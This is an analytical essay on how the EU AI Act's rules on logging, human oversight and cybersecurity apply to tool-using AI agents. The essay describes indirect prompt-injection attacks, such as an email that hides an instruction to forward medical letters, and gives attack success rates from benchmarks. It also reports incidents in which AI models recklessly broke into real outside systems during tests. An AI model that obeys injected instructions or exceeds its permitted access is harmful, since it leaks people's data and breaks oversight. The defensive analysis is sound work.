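| Agent's log | Bank | Kept with its financial-services documentation | Depends on financial services law |
| Server's log | Credit bureau | None | Depends on its contracts and other law |
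| Technical documentation | Software firm | Ten years after release | Yes |

The technical documentation would show how the firm designed the agent, but not what the agent received in January. Running the same application again would not show this either, because the bureau's record may have changed and, as Kaptein and colleagues note, the same agent can take different steps on the same task.

If the firm deleted its copy in July, it met the six-month minimum but may still have breached Article 19, which also requires the retention period to be appropriate to the intended purpose. People often discover mistakes in credit data only when they next apply for a loan, so six months looks too short for a credit agent. The firm could reply that the legislators considered six months acceptable and that longer storage exposes applicants to data leaks. The risk of leaks is a reason to store less data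 for longer, but not to delete everything as soon as the minimum has passed.

CEN's draft supports a longer period in some cases. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs must remain available until the harm can be identified and attributed. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan may lose a house to another buyer, and the bank can't undo that loss by reconsidering the application. Under the draft, a provider that lists such losses among its agent's risks would struggle to defend a six-month limit.

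A two-stage retention plan would handle this complaint. The bank and the firm could delete full replies and letters after six months, unless another law requires them to keep these longer. For as long as applicants can realistically bring claims, they could keep a reduced record with the versions, the bureau's record number, the debt figures used, the recommendation and the officer's decision. In September, the bank could then compare the record number with the applicant's own credit file to find out whether the debts belonged to someone else. It could not investigate whether the agent had misread a letter deleted in July, so a bank whose agent relies heavily on letters would also need to keep the relevant passages.

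## Human oversight: who can understand, stop and overrule the system

Logs mostly help people find out afterwards what an agent did. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the current text, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, this oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements.

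Suppose a city's welfare office uses an agent to process applications for housing benefit. The agent fetches income figures from a tax authority's server and proposes a decision. It can then send letters and payments through servers run by outside companies. The agent is high-risk because it evaluates whether people are eligible for an essential public benefit, and it would still be high-risk if a caseworker approved its proposals.

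### What the provider builds and what the deployer does

Article 14(3) requires the provider to identify oversight measures before release. The provider can build them into the system, when this is technically feasible, assign them to the deployer, or do both. For the benefits agent, the provider might build in a screen that shows the income figures behind each proposal, and a delay before any letter goes out. It might leave it to the welfare office to limit how many cases a caseworker reviews in an hour.

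This division can fail if the office connects the agent to a new tool server after release. If the provider planned its measures for an agent that only drafts letters, it may not have included a way to recall a payment.

CEN's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has separate clauses on when a provider may leave a measure to the deployer and on how much risk may remain, so providers that follow it probably cannot pass every difficult risk on to deployers. As of early December 2026, CEN does not appear to have adopted the draft.

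Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversight to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **(a)** Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies. A caseworker should know, for example, if the agent often misreads the irregular income of self-employed people.
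- **(b)** Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
- **(c)** Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "0.8", the caseworker must know whether this is the probability that a family qualifies or the share of its rent that the office would pay.
- **(d)** Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
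- **(e)** Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Point (b) is the weakest of the five because it requires only awareness. A tired caseworker who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong proposal.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The article does not define these terms. In the welfare office, competence would include knowledge of benefits law, training would cover this agent's known errors, and support would include enough time and a contact at the payment company.

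An office can easily undermine a caseworker's formal authority to overrule the system, for example by requiring a manager's signature to reject a proposal but only one click to accept it. A regulator inspecting the office should compare the procedures for accepting and rejecting proposals.

Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's measures, so the Act sets no maximum caseload. But under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If the office found that the agent was misreading the income of every self-employed applicant, it would have to suspend use of the system, not just pause one case.

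### The two-person check for biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. The deployer may not act or decide anything based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium lawfully uses such a system to find banned supporters, two people must confirm a match before staff turn anyone away. Under recital 73, one of them can be the person operating the system, and it may be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically.

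This rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The second person adds protection only if the two judgements are independent. If each reviewer misses 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If both make the same mistakes because they trust the system's suggestion, they will still miss 20%. CEN's draft has a clause on mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent.

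### Why the Act does not require approval of every action

Article 14(5) also suggests that the general rule does not require deployers to have a person approve every output of every high-risk system. If it did, the legislators would have had little reason to write a special rule that blocks action on a biometric match until people have confirmed it. For other systems, Article 14(3) requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use".

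Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says in a non-binding guide that giving people the ability to intervene in all of a system's decision cycles is in many cases "not possible or desirable". It adds that the less oversight people can exercise, the more demanding the other checks and governance must be. An agent that acts without asking therefore needs better testing and tighter limits than one that waits for approval.

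Other laws may require more human oversight than the AI Act does. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing housing benefit probably has such an effect, so the welfare office may need a person to decide on refusals even if Article 14 of the AI Act alone would allow lighter oversight.

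Kaptein and colleagues argue that human approval deals with one proposed action, and that the steps leading up to it may already contain a violation. For example, the benefits agent might send an applicant's medical letter to an outside translation server and only then ask a caseworker to approve the decision. The caseworker could judge the decision correctly without noticing that the applicant's health data had already left the office.

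### Approval, live monitoring and later review

People can oversee a tool call at three points. A caseworker can approve the call before the agent sends it, watch the agent work and stop it if something looks wrong, or afterwards review what it did. Which of these is adequate depends largely on whether anyone can undo the call.

A caseworker can reverse some of the benefits agent's tool calls, such as a mistaken hold on next month's payment, but not others, such as an email that sends an applicant's medical details to the applicant's landlord.

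| Form of oversight | Hold on a payment (reversible) | Medical details sent to the landlord (irreversible) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the call | Can prevent the mistake, but takes staff time for every hold | Can prevent the harm if the caseworker checks the recipient and the attachment |
| Live monitoring with a stop function | Works if someone notices before the payment date | Usually too late for this email, but can prevent the next one |
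| Review afterwards | Works if the review takes place before the payment date | Can lead to an apology, compensation and a repair, but the landlord has read the letter |

A call that looks reversible can become irreversible with time. If the office reviews holds once a month, a family may miss its rent and receive an eviction notice before anyone lifts the hold. The office therefore has to compare how fast people can respond with how fast the harm occurs. Live monitoring can prevent a harm only if

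$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{halt}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose the agent schedules a wrong payment two hours before the payment company sends it. If the office needs 30 minutes to notice, an hour to decide and 15 minutes to cancel, it has 15 minutes to spare. An email the agent sends may arrive within a second, so no caseworker can react in time. CEN's draft has clauses on the reaction timeframe and on cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

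The provider can sometimes change the right-hand side of the inequality. If the agent holds outgoing emails in a queue for an hour, a person has time to stop one. An hour's delay does little harm to a benefits letter but would be unacceptable for an ambulance dispatch. When the provider cannot delay or undo a call, only prior approval, of the three forms, lets a person prevent the harm. If nobody could give that approval competently and in time, the provider should remove the function from the agent. Limiting the agent's permissions in this way also matters for cybersecurity.

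CEN's draft groups oversight measures into continuous monitoring, alert-triggered intervention and retrospective review. Alerts reduce the need for constant attention. For example, the benefits agent could notify a caseworker when its refusal rate doubles or the tax server starts returning blank fields. But alerts about unusual patterns will not reveal a single email sent to the wrong person.

Overseers can also review the system as a whole afterwards. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* gives the example of an AI system that decides on salary increases, where the overseers check only that the system stays within a defined level of parity, rather than analysing individual decisions. This can reveal a bias that no single case would show. It does little for an employee whose own salary decision was wrong while the averages looked fair, so an employer that relies on it also needs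 a way for people to complain.

### Why the stop button may not stop the job

The stop button in an agent's interface normally acts on the host, the program that calls the model and sends its tool calls to outside servers. The host then stops asking the model for output and sends no more tool calls. It does not control the outside server, which may already be working on a request.

For example, the benefits agent might send the payment company one call containing 400 payments. The server checks the file, returns "accepted" with a job number, and schedules the payments for 6 p.m. At 4 p.m. a caseworker sees that the agent used last year's rent limits and presses stop. The agent halts at once and the screen shows "stopped". At 6 p.m. the payment company still sends all 400 payments, because nobody has told it to cancel the job.

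Closing the connection does not stop the job either, because the job no longer depends on it. The office needs to send a separate cancellation request, which the payment company must accept before the company's own deadline. The 2025 version of MCP had a standard cancellation notice, but a server could ignore it if the work was already complete or could not be cancelled. A client that sends a cancellation must therefore still check what the server did.

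A complete stop procedure for this agent would have several steps:

1. Ordinary software outside the model blocks all new calls, including automatic retries.
2. The host lists every job that a server has accepted but not confirmed as finished.
3. The host requests cancellation of each job, and a person telephones the company if its server has no cancel function.
4. The host checks each job's final status and shows the caseworker which ones it could not stop.
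5. A caseworker repairs any task that the agent left half done.

The model should not be responsible for any of these steps, because instructing a model to accept human oversight does not guarantee that it will.

The last step matters because stopping can cause harm. If the agent has closed a family's old claim but not yet opened the new one, an immediate halt leaves the family with no benefit. Article 14(4)(e) requires the system to halt "in a safe state", so the provider has to work out which interruptions are dangerous and whether the system should finish or reverse the current task before it stops.

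A provider could argue that Article 14(4)(e) covers only the AI system, which does not include a payment company's server, so the button complies once the agent stops. Article 14(2) supports a broader reading, because oversight must aim to minimise risk, and stopping the agent does not minimise the risk from 400 wrong payments. Even on the narrower reading, the provider must explain the button's limits, because Article 14(4)(a) requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limitations. A screen that shows "stopped" while an outside job is still running misleads them about what the button has stopped.

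### How much time approval takes

The welfare office's agent proposes 600 decisions a day. If a caseworker spends 30 seconds on each, approval takes

$$600 \times 30 = 18{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 5 \text{ hours}$$

This is most of one person's working day, even without breaks or difficult cases. If the office approved tool calls instead of decisions and the agent made eight calls per application, reviewing them at the same 30 seconds per item would take 40 hours a day.

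If the agent's workload grows to 3,000 decisions a day, approving them at 30 seconds each would take 25 hours, or five caseworkers for five hours each. If the office keeps only one reviewer for five hours, that person has six seconds per decision, barely enough to read a name and an amount. The office would struggle to show that it was providing the "necessary support".

Thirty seconds may be too short. A caseworker might need five minutes to check an income figure against a payslip and the rent against a contract. At that pace, 600 decisions take 50 hours and 3,000 take 250 hours, or fifty people working five hours each. That much review time would cancel much of the saving from using an agent.

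Kaptein and colleagues conclude that approval does not scale when a large number of agents generate more requests than people can meaningfully review. They recommend invoking it selectively and giving reviewers the relevant context. The welfare office could do this by treating refusals and grants differently:

| Daily plan for 3,000 decisions | Cases reviewed | Time per case | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
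| Approve everything quickly | 3,000 | 30 seconds | 25 hours |
| Check everything properly | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 250 hours |
| Check all 600 refusals and 5% of the 2,400 grants | 720 | 5 minutes | 60 hours |

The selective plan takes more than twice as long as quick approval, so an office that only wants a signature on every file will not choose it. But with the selective plan, each refused family's case gets a real check before the decision takes effect.

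The daily sample of 120 grants serves a different purpose, which is to detect recurring errors. If 2% of the grants are wrong, the agent makes 48 such mistakes a day, for example by paying a family too little, and the sample contains between two and three of them on average. The probability that it contains none is 0.98^120, or about 9%, so the office will probably notice the problem within a day or two if its reviewers recognise the errors. However, most of the 48 families will still receive the wrong amount until the office finds the cause and corrects the earlier decisions.

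### How well people catch AI errors

These calculations assume that a reviewer with enough time will notice a mistake. Several experiments give reasons to doubt it.

In 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported a randomised trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other half. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

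The trial was small and used written cases, but its participants had more AI training than many caseworkers are likely to receive. Its results suggest that the training that Article 26(2) requires will not be enough by itself.

Experience in the subject seems to help more, though not enough. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A welfare office that has its newest staff review an agent's work, because the agent does the difficult part, may be choosing the people least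 able to notice the agent's errors.

Reviewers may also fail to correct an AI system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, also from 2025, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates of different racial groups in 1,526 scenarios. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants chose candidates from all groups at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The jobs were not real, and professional recruiters might have been more careful. But the result gives deployers a reason not to rely on reviewers to correct a discriminatory system case by case.

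None of these experiments tested people who approve an agent's tool calls, and that task may be harder. A radiologist sees the image, while a caseworker may see only the agent's summary of records on several servers. The experiments also showed participants many errors. In ordinary use, a reviewer might accept hundreds of correct proposals before a wrong one appears, which makes it difficult to stay alert.

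An office can test how well its reviewers catch mistakes. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system shows deliberate mistakes to test whether users rely on it too much, and CEN's draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias. Suppose the welfare office inserts 50 false proposals over a month, with software that keeps them from reaching any real server, and its reviewers catch 30. If the agent also makes 240 real mistakes among 12,000 proposals and the reviewers catch the same share, they miss about 96. The office can then decide whether to slow the reviews down, improve the screen or take a function away from the agent.

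Reviewers may hand the checking to another AI system. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded a model's answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A second AI system can be a useful check, but a deployer that counts its output as human judgement has less human oversight than its records show.

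### Who takes the blame

Melanie Fink, a legal scholar who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act, similarly argues that people are not good at double-checking algorithmic outputs, and that having a human in the loop must not become an excuse to weaken other safeguards (Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

If a deployer ignores that warning, the overseer can be blamed for failures they could not prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the welfare office, the record of approvals would show that a caseworker accepted a wrong refusal at 3:42 p.m., but it might not show that 200 other cases were waiting or that the screen left out the relevant payslip. McClune adds that the person who gets penalised is the same person the Act requires to be able to override the system.

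Several provisions of the Act address this criticism. The duties, and the fines for breaching them, fall on providers and deployers. A caseworker who acts for the office is not a deployer and cannot be fined under the Act for missing an error. Under Article 14, a provider also cannot substitute human oversight for the other requirements, so a provider whose agent was trained on poor data still breaches Article 10 even if a person approves every decision.

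The philosophy paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first three together are sufficient for moral responsibility. On this account, a caseworker who has six seconds per case and cannot cancel a payment is not an effective overseer. Whoever designed the job is responsible for that failure, which may also breach Article 14 or Article 26(2).

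These replies are convincing about how the law should allocate responsibility, but they do less to protect the caseworker at work. The Act does not stop an employer from disciplining an employee for a missed error, and Article 26(3) largely lets the employer decide how the work is organised. The office could reduce the problem by logging how long the reviewer had and how many cases were waiting, as well as what the reviewer saw. An investigator could then judge whether a careful person would have caught the mistake.

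*The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts that oversight is a necessary safeguard, but argues that the current concept of it rests on problematic assumptions about human judgement, access to knowledge and institutional responsibility. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* asks whether oversight might lead people to trust AI more than they should. For example, an applicant who reads that a caseworker reviewed a decision may not appeal it, even if the review took only a few seconds.

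A human overseer can still be valuable without reliably detecting errors. Fink points out that people can provide the "ear", or fair hearing, to which people affected by a decision are entitled. A caseworker can listen to an applicant explain that a low income figure came from a month in hospital, ask for a document that the agent never requested, and change the decision. The office has to give the caseworker time to talk to applicants, and approving 3,000 proposals a day would leave none.

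## Cybersecurity: attacks on the system and through its tools

An applicant's email can contain text that an agent treats as an instruction. The resulting proposal may look normal, so the caseworker who approves it may not notice the outside influence. Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider to make a high-risk system resilient to such manipulation and to ordinary errors.

### What Article 15 requires

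Article 15(1), as given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three throughout their lifecycle. A benefits agent that resists manipulation when the welfare office buys it, but becomes easy to manipulate after a model update, would not meet that standard. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy (Article 15(3)) and the level of cybersecurity the provider tested (Article 13). Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance metrics, but does not name cybersecurity.

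Article 15(4) deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside the system or in its environment, even without an attacker. If the tax authority's server fails and returns last year's income figures, the agent should detect the old date and leave the case open. The paragraph mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to handle such failures. It also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn.

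Article 15(5) deals with attackers. Nannini and colleagues cite Article 15(4) for cybersecurity, but the duty is in paragraph 5. A high-risk system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. The paragraph names five AI-specific problems that the provider's measures must address where appropriate:

- **Data poisoning** is the manipulation of training data. Someone with access to the welfare office's old case files could add false entries that teach the next version of the agent to distrust one group of applicants.
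- **Model poisoning** is the manipulation of pre-trained components that a developer uses in training, such as a free model that someone alters before the developer downloads it.
- **Adversarial examples** are inputs designed to make a model err, such as a scanned payslip with a faint pattern that causes the agent to misread the amount.
- **Confidentiality attacks** extract information that the system should protect. Recital 76, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.
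- **Model flaws** have no definition in the Act. The term presumably covers weaknesses in the model that an attacker can exploit.

The provider's measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for these problems, so a filter that only tries to block attacks is not enough. The list of problems is open-ended. It does not mention instructions hidden in emails or web pages, but they fit the description of an input designed to cause a mistake.

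*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which earlier scholarship had largely neglected. For agents, a central difficulty is deciding who counts as an unauthorised third party.

### How a tool server widens the exposure

A language model receives the user's request and a server's reply as text in the same context, and nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from data. Anyone who can influence the reply may therefore be able to influence the agent. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker may only need to write an email that the agent will later read, without having access to the agent or the server.

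A tool's description creates a similar vulnerability. The model chooses tools by their descriptions, so a misleading one can lead it to choose the wrong tool or send a server more data than the task requires. The danger can also arise after the office has checked and approved a server, if the server changes its descriptions or behaviour.

Attackers can also target credentials, such as the access tokens that prove to a server that a caller has permission. An agent that uses ten servers may hold ten tokens, and a thief who obtains one can call the server it belongs to without going through the agent.

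An agent can also misuse its legitimate access. In the "confused deputy" problem, an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of this problem, in which untrusted content leads the agent to use the authority of the person it works for. For example, an applicant who cannot open other people's files could send an email that manipulates the agent into opening them.

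### Does Article 15(5) cover each case?

| Event | Unauthorised third party? | Most relevant rule |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant hides an instruction in an email | Yes | Article 15(5) |
| A server's operator writes a description to mislead the agent | Probably | Article 15(5) |
| The operator writes a confusing description by mistake | No | Article 15(4) |
| An intruder takes over an approved server and changes a tool | Yes | Article 15(5) |
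| A thief calls the server directly with the agent's credential | Yes, but the agent's behaviour may not change | Article 15(5) in part |
| The agent misuses its access without any outside influence | No | Article 15(1) and (4) |

The applicant in the first row had no permission to direct the agent that reads the office's email, even if, as a provider could argue, the applicant was allowed to write to the office.

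Article 15(5) is harder to apply to the operator of an approved server. The word "unauthorised" there describes the party rather than the act, and the office has authorised this company to supply tools. Read literally, the paragraph might therefore not cover a supplier that turns malicious. The better reading is that the operator has authority only to provide the agreed service. Otherwise, approving a server once would remove the duty to protect the agent against it, even though approval gives the supplier more access.

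Stolen credentials fit the wording of Article 15(5) less well. If a thief uses the agent's token to read files directly from the server, the agent's use, outputs and performance stay the same. Recital 76 is broader, since it mentions attacks on a system's digital assets and on the underlying computer infrastructure, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Article 15(5) probably requires the provider to protect credentials stored in the agent, because a thief could also use them to interfere with its work. Detecting a stolen token used elsewhere is mainly a task for the server's operator.

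A caseworker who tells the agent to approve a friend's claim is not a third party either, because he or she works for the deployer. Access controls can prevent this, but Article 15(5) does not clearly require them for that purpose.

### Harm that an agent does to outside systems

The last row of the table includes accidents in which the agent itself causes the breach. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

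Nobody had hijacked these models, so the incidents were not attacks on an AI system under Article 15(5). Cybersecurity testing is also not among the high-risk uses in Annex III. If a high-risk agent did something similar, an authority would have to rely mainly on the rules on risk management, consistent performance and resilience to errors. Those rules are also an imperfect fit, because Article 9, on risk management, concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a break-in that only costs another company money may involve none of them.

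Article 15(5) is hard to read as covering such accidents. The words "model flaws" offer some support, since a flaw can cause harm without an attacker, but they appear in a sentence about AI-specific vulnerabilities, in a paragraph whose first sentence is about third parties.

Some events involve both kinds of harm. For example, an outsider's email might manipulate the benefits agent into sending false data to the tax authority. Article 15(5) covers the manipulation, but the tax authority still has to protect its own server. An agent with no network route to an outside system cannot damage it, whatever the cause of the agent's behaviour.

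### How often attacks on agents succeed

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, measures how often agents follow an attacker's instructions while working on 40 ordinary tasks. In the main results, which cover 19 models without added defences, a language model judge classed an average of 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a rule-based check classed 15.4% as compromised. The attacks also made agents less likely to complete the user's task, so an attack that fails to take control may still do harm.

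Newer models were not consistently safer. By the judge's count, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5, 12.6% with GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. The comparison with Nano is rough because the two larger models did not face all the attacks that Nano did. A small model may also resist some attacks only because it cannot carry out what the attacker wants. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these rates may not hold for the best current agents, but they are still a reason for a provider to repeat its security tests whenever it changes the model.

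Whether an attack succeeds also depends on how far into a series of tool calls the agent encounters the hidden instruction. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, found that this depth influenced the result more than the wording style or the number of steps allowed. Cleaning only the first tool reply would have caught 67% of the successful attacks and missed the rest.

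In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Haiku resisted every attack. Rashidi attributes this partly to real resistance to the instructions and partly to the model's caution in calling tools. A cautious agent reads fewer hostile replies, but it may also do less of the work the office bought it to do. An agent that resists all of 100 independent attacks could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers who study a particular agent may also succeed more often than a fixed set of test attacks.

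### Surveys of exposed servers

*Exposed by Design* (2026) searched eleven public sources in July 2026 and confirmed about 640 active MCP servers on the internet. It tested 414 of them and recorded 380 findings under "authentication deficiencies", meaning weaknesses in how a server checks who is calling. One server can have several findings, so the number of affected servers may be lower than 380. But the number of findings is high enough that a provider should not assume that a public server checks its callers properly.

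The sample is also a small share of the total. The researchers cite an estimate by Censys, a company that scans the internet, of more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints in May 2026. Servers inside company networks do not appear in such scans and may be better or worse protected.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) confirmed each server by sending MCP's opening handshake, which the protocol's July 2026 version removed. Future surveys will need new methods, because a scan that relies on the handshake will miss servers that support only the new version.

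A missing access check matters most when a tool can change something or return private data. A weather server can answer anyone without harm, but if a server holding applicants' income figures does so, an attacker can get the data directly, without tricking the agent.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

The simplest defence is to instruct the agent never to send personal data to outsiders. Kaptein and colleagues point out that this makes a violation less likely but cannot prevent one, since the model may misread the instruction or an attacker may get it to do something else. Removing the agent's permission to send email does prevent it from emailing personal data. Nannini and colleagues likewise argue for minimising an agent's privileges through controls outside the generative model.

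| Defence | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent's account has only the functions and records that the task needs | Misuse of the access that remains |
| Short-lived credentials | Each token expires within minutes and works on only one server | A manipulated agent still holds a valid token |
| Authorisation per call | A separate program checks every call against the user, the task and the record concerned | A series of calls that each look legitimate |
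| Pinned tool versions | The host blocks a tool if its description or inputs differ from the approved version | Changes to a remote server's hidden code |
| Isolation | A tool or program runs without access to other files and networks | Hostile text in the result that it returns |

A check at login is not enough to authorise each call, because a valid token shows that the call comes from the benefits agent but not that the agent needs this applicant's file for this case. A gateway between the agent and its servers can check each file request against the case and refuse the call if they don't match. The gateway is safer outside the agent's own program, because a check that runs inside it may fail when the agent does.

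Pinning works best for software the office runs itself, where it can keep the exact version it tested. With a remote server, the host can compare only what the server sends, so the operator could change what an address-lookup tool does with the addresses without changing the tool's description.

Isolation is especially important for agents that can write and run code. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function for sending email and so bypasses the tool the company controls. A rule about the official email tool would not stop this, but blocking all other outgoing network connections would. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that MCP servers often run with broad access to their host computers, so the office may need to isolate the servers it installs as well as the agent.

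None of these measures deals fully with harm that builds up over many permitted calls. Opening one applicant's file is normal, but opening 5,000 in a night suggests theft. Surapani and colleagues list limits on such totals among the field's main unsolved problems. A simple cap, such as 200 files a day, is easy to enforce, but an attacker who stays within it can still take 6,000 files in 30 days.

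### An email agent with read access only

Suppose the welfare office uses an agent to read a shared mailbox of 50,000 messages and summarise what applicants have sent. One applicant's email contains a hidden instruction to forward other people's medical letters to an outside address.

If the agent's account can read, send and delete messages, the office's main protection is the model's ability to recognise the attack. If the model follows the instruction, the mail server sends the letters because the account has permission.

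If the agent has read access only, the mail server rejects its request to send, so the letters do not leave by this route even if the model is completely deceived. The rejected request also gives the office a warning, since an agent that only writes summaries has no reason to send anything.

Read access can still expose the letters if the agent has another way to send data out. A web search tool is enough, because a search request sends text chosen by the model to another company. The office therefore has to examine the agent's tools together, since switching off the send function achieves little if a web tool remains.

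The office can also limit how much data an attack could leak. A gateway could issue a token that works for ten minutes and opens only the messages in the current case. If the case has 12 messages, a successful attack exposes 12 instead of 50,000.

The attacker can still corrupt the summary. The email might cause the agent to report that an applicant has no income, and a caseworker who relies on the summary may then approve a false claim. Access limits cannot prevent this, because the agent needs to be able to write summaries. The office could have ordinary software take income figures directly from the tax authority and show them beside the summary, so that the caseworker can see any contradiction.

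With these limits, the agent can no longer answer simple questions from applicants, and a caseworker has to send each reply. The office might restore part of that function with a separate program that sends only standard messages, and only to the address in the applicant's file. The agent would choose the message but could not change the recipient or add an attachment.

### What "appropriate" security can mean

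Under Article 15(5), an agent that handles outsiders' emails can probably count as "resilient" even if no defence stops every attack. The provision requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and it lists detection and response alongside prevention, which would be unnecessary if the law required every attack to fail.

But a low success rate is not automatically appropriate. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and *n* attacks are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

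$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

*INFUSE* measured an attack success rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.4. At that rate, 20 attacks would have a 93% chance of at least one success. If the provider reduced the rate to 1%, the chance would fall to 18%, but 20 attacks a month would bring it back to about 91% over a year. Real attacks are not fully independent, since copies of the same email will often all fail or all work. But an attacker can also test many versions on a copy of the same model and send only the best one.

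An office that expects attempted attacks over a year should therefore plan for one to succeed and focus on how much damage it could do. A 1% failure rate may well be acceptable for an agent that can only summarise 12 messages. It would be very hard to defend for an agent that can email any file to any address, because nobody can retrieve the data afterwards and stronger protection is available at little cost.

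The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, takes a similar approach. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance accepts that manufacturers cannot eliminate all cybersecurity risk, but they must address the remaining risk sufficiently, judged by a legal threshold rather than their own risk tolerance or costs. If the available measures are not enough, they may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. The guidance does not govern Article 15, but its reasoning also suits agents, so a provider that cannot make sending email safe enough should sell the agent without that function.

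The meaning of "appropriate" also changes over time, because the Act refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art. Nannini and colleagues observe that recent surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late for the January 2026 working draft of the European cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282. The version CEN adopts may cover these attacks. If it does not, a provider that follows it may have a presumption of conformity and still be vulnerable to well-known attacks. The provider would be wise to test against those attacks anyway, using its own tools and permissions, and to record the results, the number of attempts and the scoring method.

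### The link to the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", which include both connected devices and software. A high-risk agent that is also such a product can use its compliance with the CRA to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* gives the CRA's three conditions:

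- The product meets the CRA's essential cybersecurity requirements.
- The manufacturer's processes, such as those for handling vulnerabilities, meet the CRA's requirements too.
- The product's EU declaration of conformity under the CRA demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The last condition limits how much work this shortcut saves. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 77*, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system, AI-specific vulnerabilities and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. A manufacturer that encrypts its connections but never tests for hidden instructions would have a weak case. The rule also does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the provider must show separately that the agent copes with outdated or missing data.

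The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3). According to recital 19, this was done to make the link between the two laws more visible, and their relationship should stay the same. *Article 42* also offers another route, a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme, which creates a presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers once the Official Journal has published the scheme's references.

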